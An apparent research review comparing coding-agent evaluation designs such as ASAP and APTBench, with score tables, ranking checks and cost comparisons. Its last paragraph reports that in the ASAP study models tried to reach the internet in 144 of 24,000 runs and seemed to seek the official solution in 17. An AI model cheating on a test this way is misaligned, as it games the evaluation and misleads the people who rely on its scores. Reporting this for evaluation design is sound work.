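Post-training roughly doubled how often both models revised their code after a failed test. Part of the increase may come from the evaluation setup, because the base models used ASAP and the post-trained models used the ordinary scaffold. A revision also doesn't necessarily fix the code.

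The two base models have similar success rates but different weaknesses. In a closer look at 100 tasks, 63.3% of MiMo's non-empty patches were correct, compared with 43.6% of Qwen's, but MiMo more often finished without a patch. Qin and colleagues suggest training Qwen to make more precise repairs and MiMo to move from exploration to editing.

### What the opening steps give away

The three recorded steps show the model the format, but they can also reveal how the project is organized and which files may matter. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps don't reveal the solution. They stopped at three because some longer openings included parts of the official fix. They also measured how much the three steps help, using 100 tasks.

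| Recorded steps shown | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00% | 28.00% |
| 1 | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| 3 | 33.00% | 42.00% |

MiMo leads each time, and its lead grows from 4 points to 9. The opening may help MiMo more because its main weakness is moving from exploration to editing. When another model wrote the three opening steps, scores changed by at most 3 points, so the source of the steps seems to matter less than their number.

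Both models solved about a quarter of the tasks without any recorded steps, so strong base models no longer depend on them. Weaker models might, but the comparison did not include any. The recorded opening also replaces some of the early reading where agents often go wrong, so ASAP may underestimate how often a model would look in the wrong place if it started on its own.

### Rankings after fine-tuning and the link to APTBench

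To find out whether ASAP's ranking survives later training, Qin and colleagues trained four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples.

| Model | Base, with ASAP | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 37.47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 24.60% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 19.60% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.12% | 18.70% |

The four models stayed in the same order, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. The gap between the two weaker models and the two stronger ones narrowed, with the weaker models gaining about 12 points each and the stronger ones about 3. A low ASAP score therefore partly reflected missing skills that a short period of training could supply. Qin and colleagues treat the result only as a consistency check.

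The ASAP study mentions APTBench as earlier work but does not compare the two tests' scores. Two base models appear in both the ASAP study and the original APTBench study, and they rank in opposite orders. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a slightly higher APTBench software average than GLM-4.5, but GLM-4.5 solved more than twice as many tasks with ASAP.

The reversal occurs because GLM-4.5 scored zero on APTBench's bug-fix commands. The model resolved 16% of real issues by writing its own commands, so an inability to write them can't explain the zero. Two models are too few to judge either test. A proper comparison would run both tests on the same larger group of models and check which better predicts results after identical post-training.

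### Cost and repeatability

The designs differ in when the tester has to pay and in what can change from one run to the next.

| Design | Work needed to test a new model | Main source of variation | What it adds to a next-step test | What it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOEval | One call per recorded step | The model's own randomness | The model's own reasoning | Recovery from its mistakes |
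| SOP | At most one call per recorded step | One early mismatch discards the rest of a task | A penalty for errors that end a run | Recovery and valid alternatives |
| Stored outcomes | One choice per decision point | Outcomes that change when the builder reruns them | Credit based on results | The tested model's own later steps |
| Spreadsheet benchmark | Roughly one call per user action, and a simulated spreadsheet | Small differences between runs | Effects of accepted suggestions | Realistic acceptance by users |
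| ASAP | Many calls per task, and a working environment | The model's randomness and the environment | Exploration, recovery and stopping | The first three steps |

SOEval and SOP need no more model calls than an ordinary offline test, but the tester can't run the steps of one task in parallel, because each step's history depends on the model's previous answers. Storing outcomes shifts most of the work to building the test, which took more than 3,000 runs for about 1,000 questions. After that, testing another model takes as little work as giving it a multiple-choice exam.

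ASAP needs by far the most model calls. At 30 steps per run, one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task takes up to 15,000 calls, and eight attempts take up to 120,000, compared with 5,982 for APTBench. A live environment also has to be secured against cheating, although cheating was rare among base models. Qin and colleagues found that a model tried to reach the internet in 144 of 24,000 runs and seemed to be looking for the official solution in 17.
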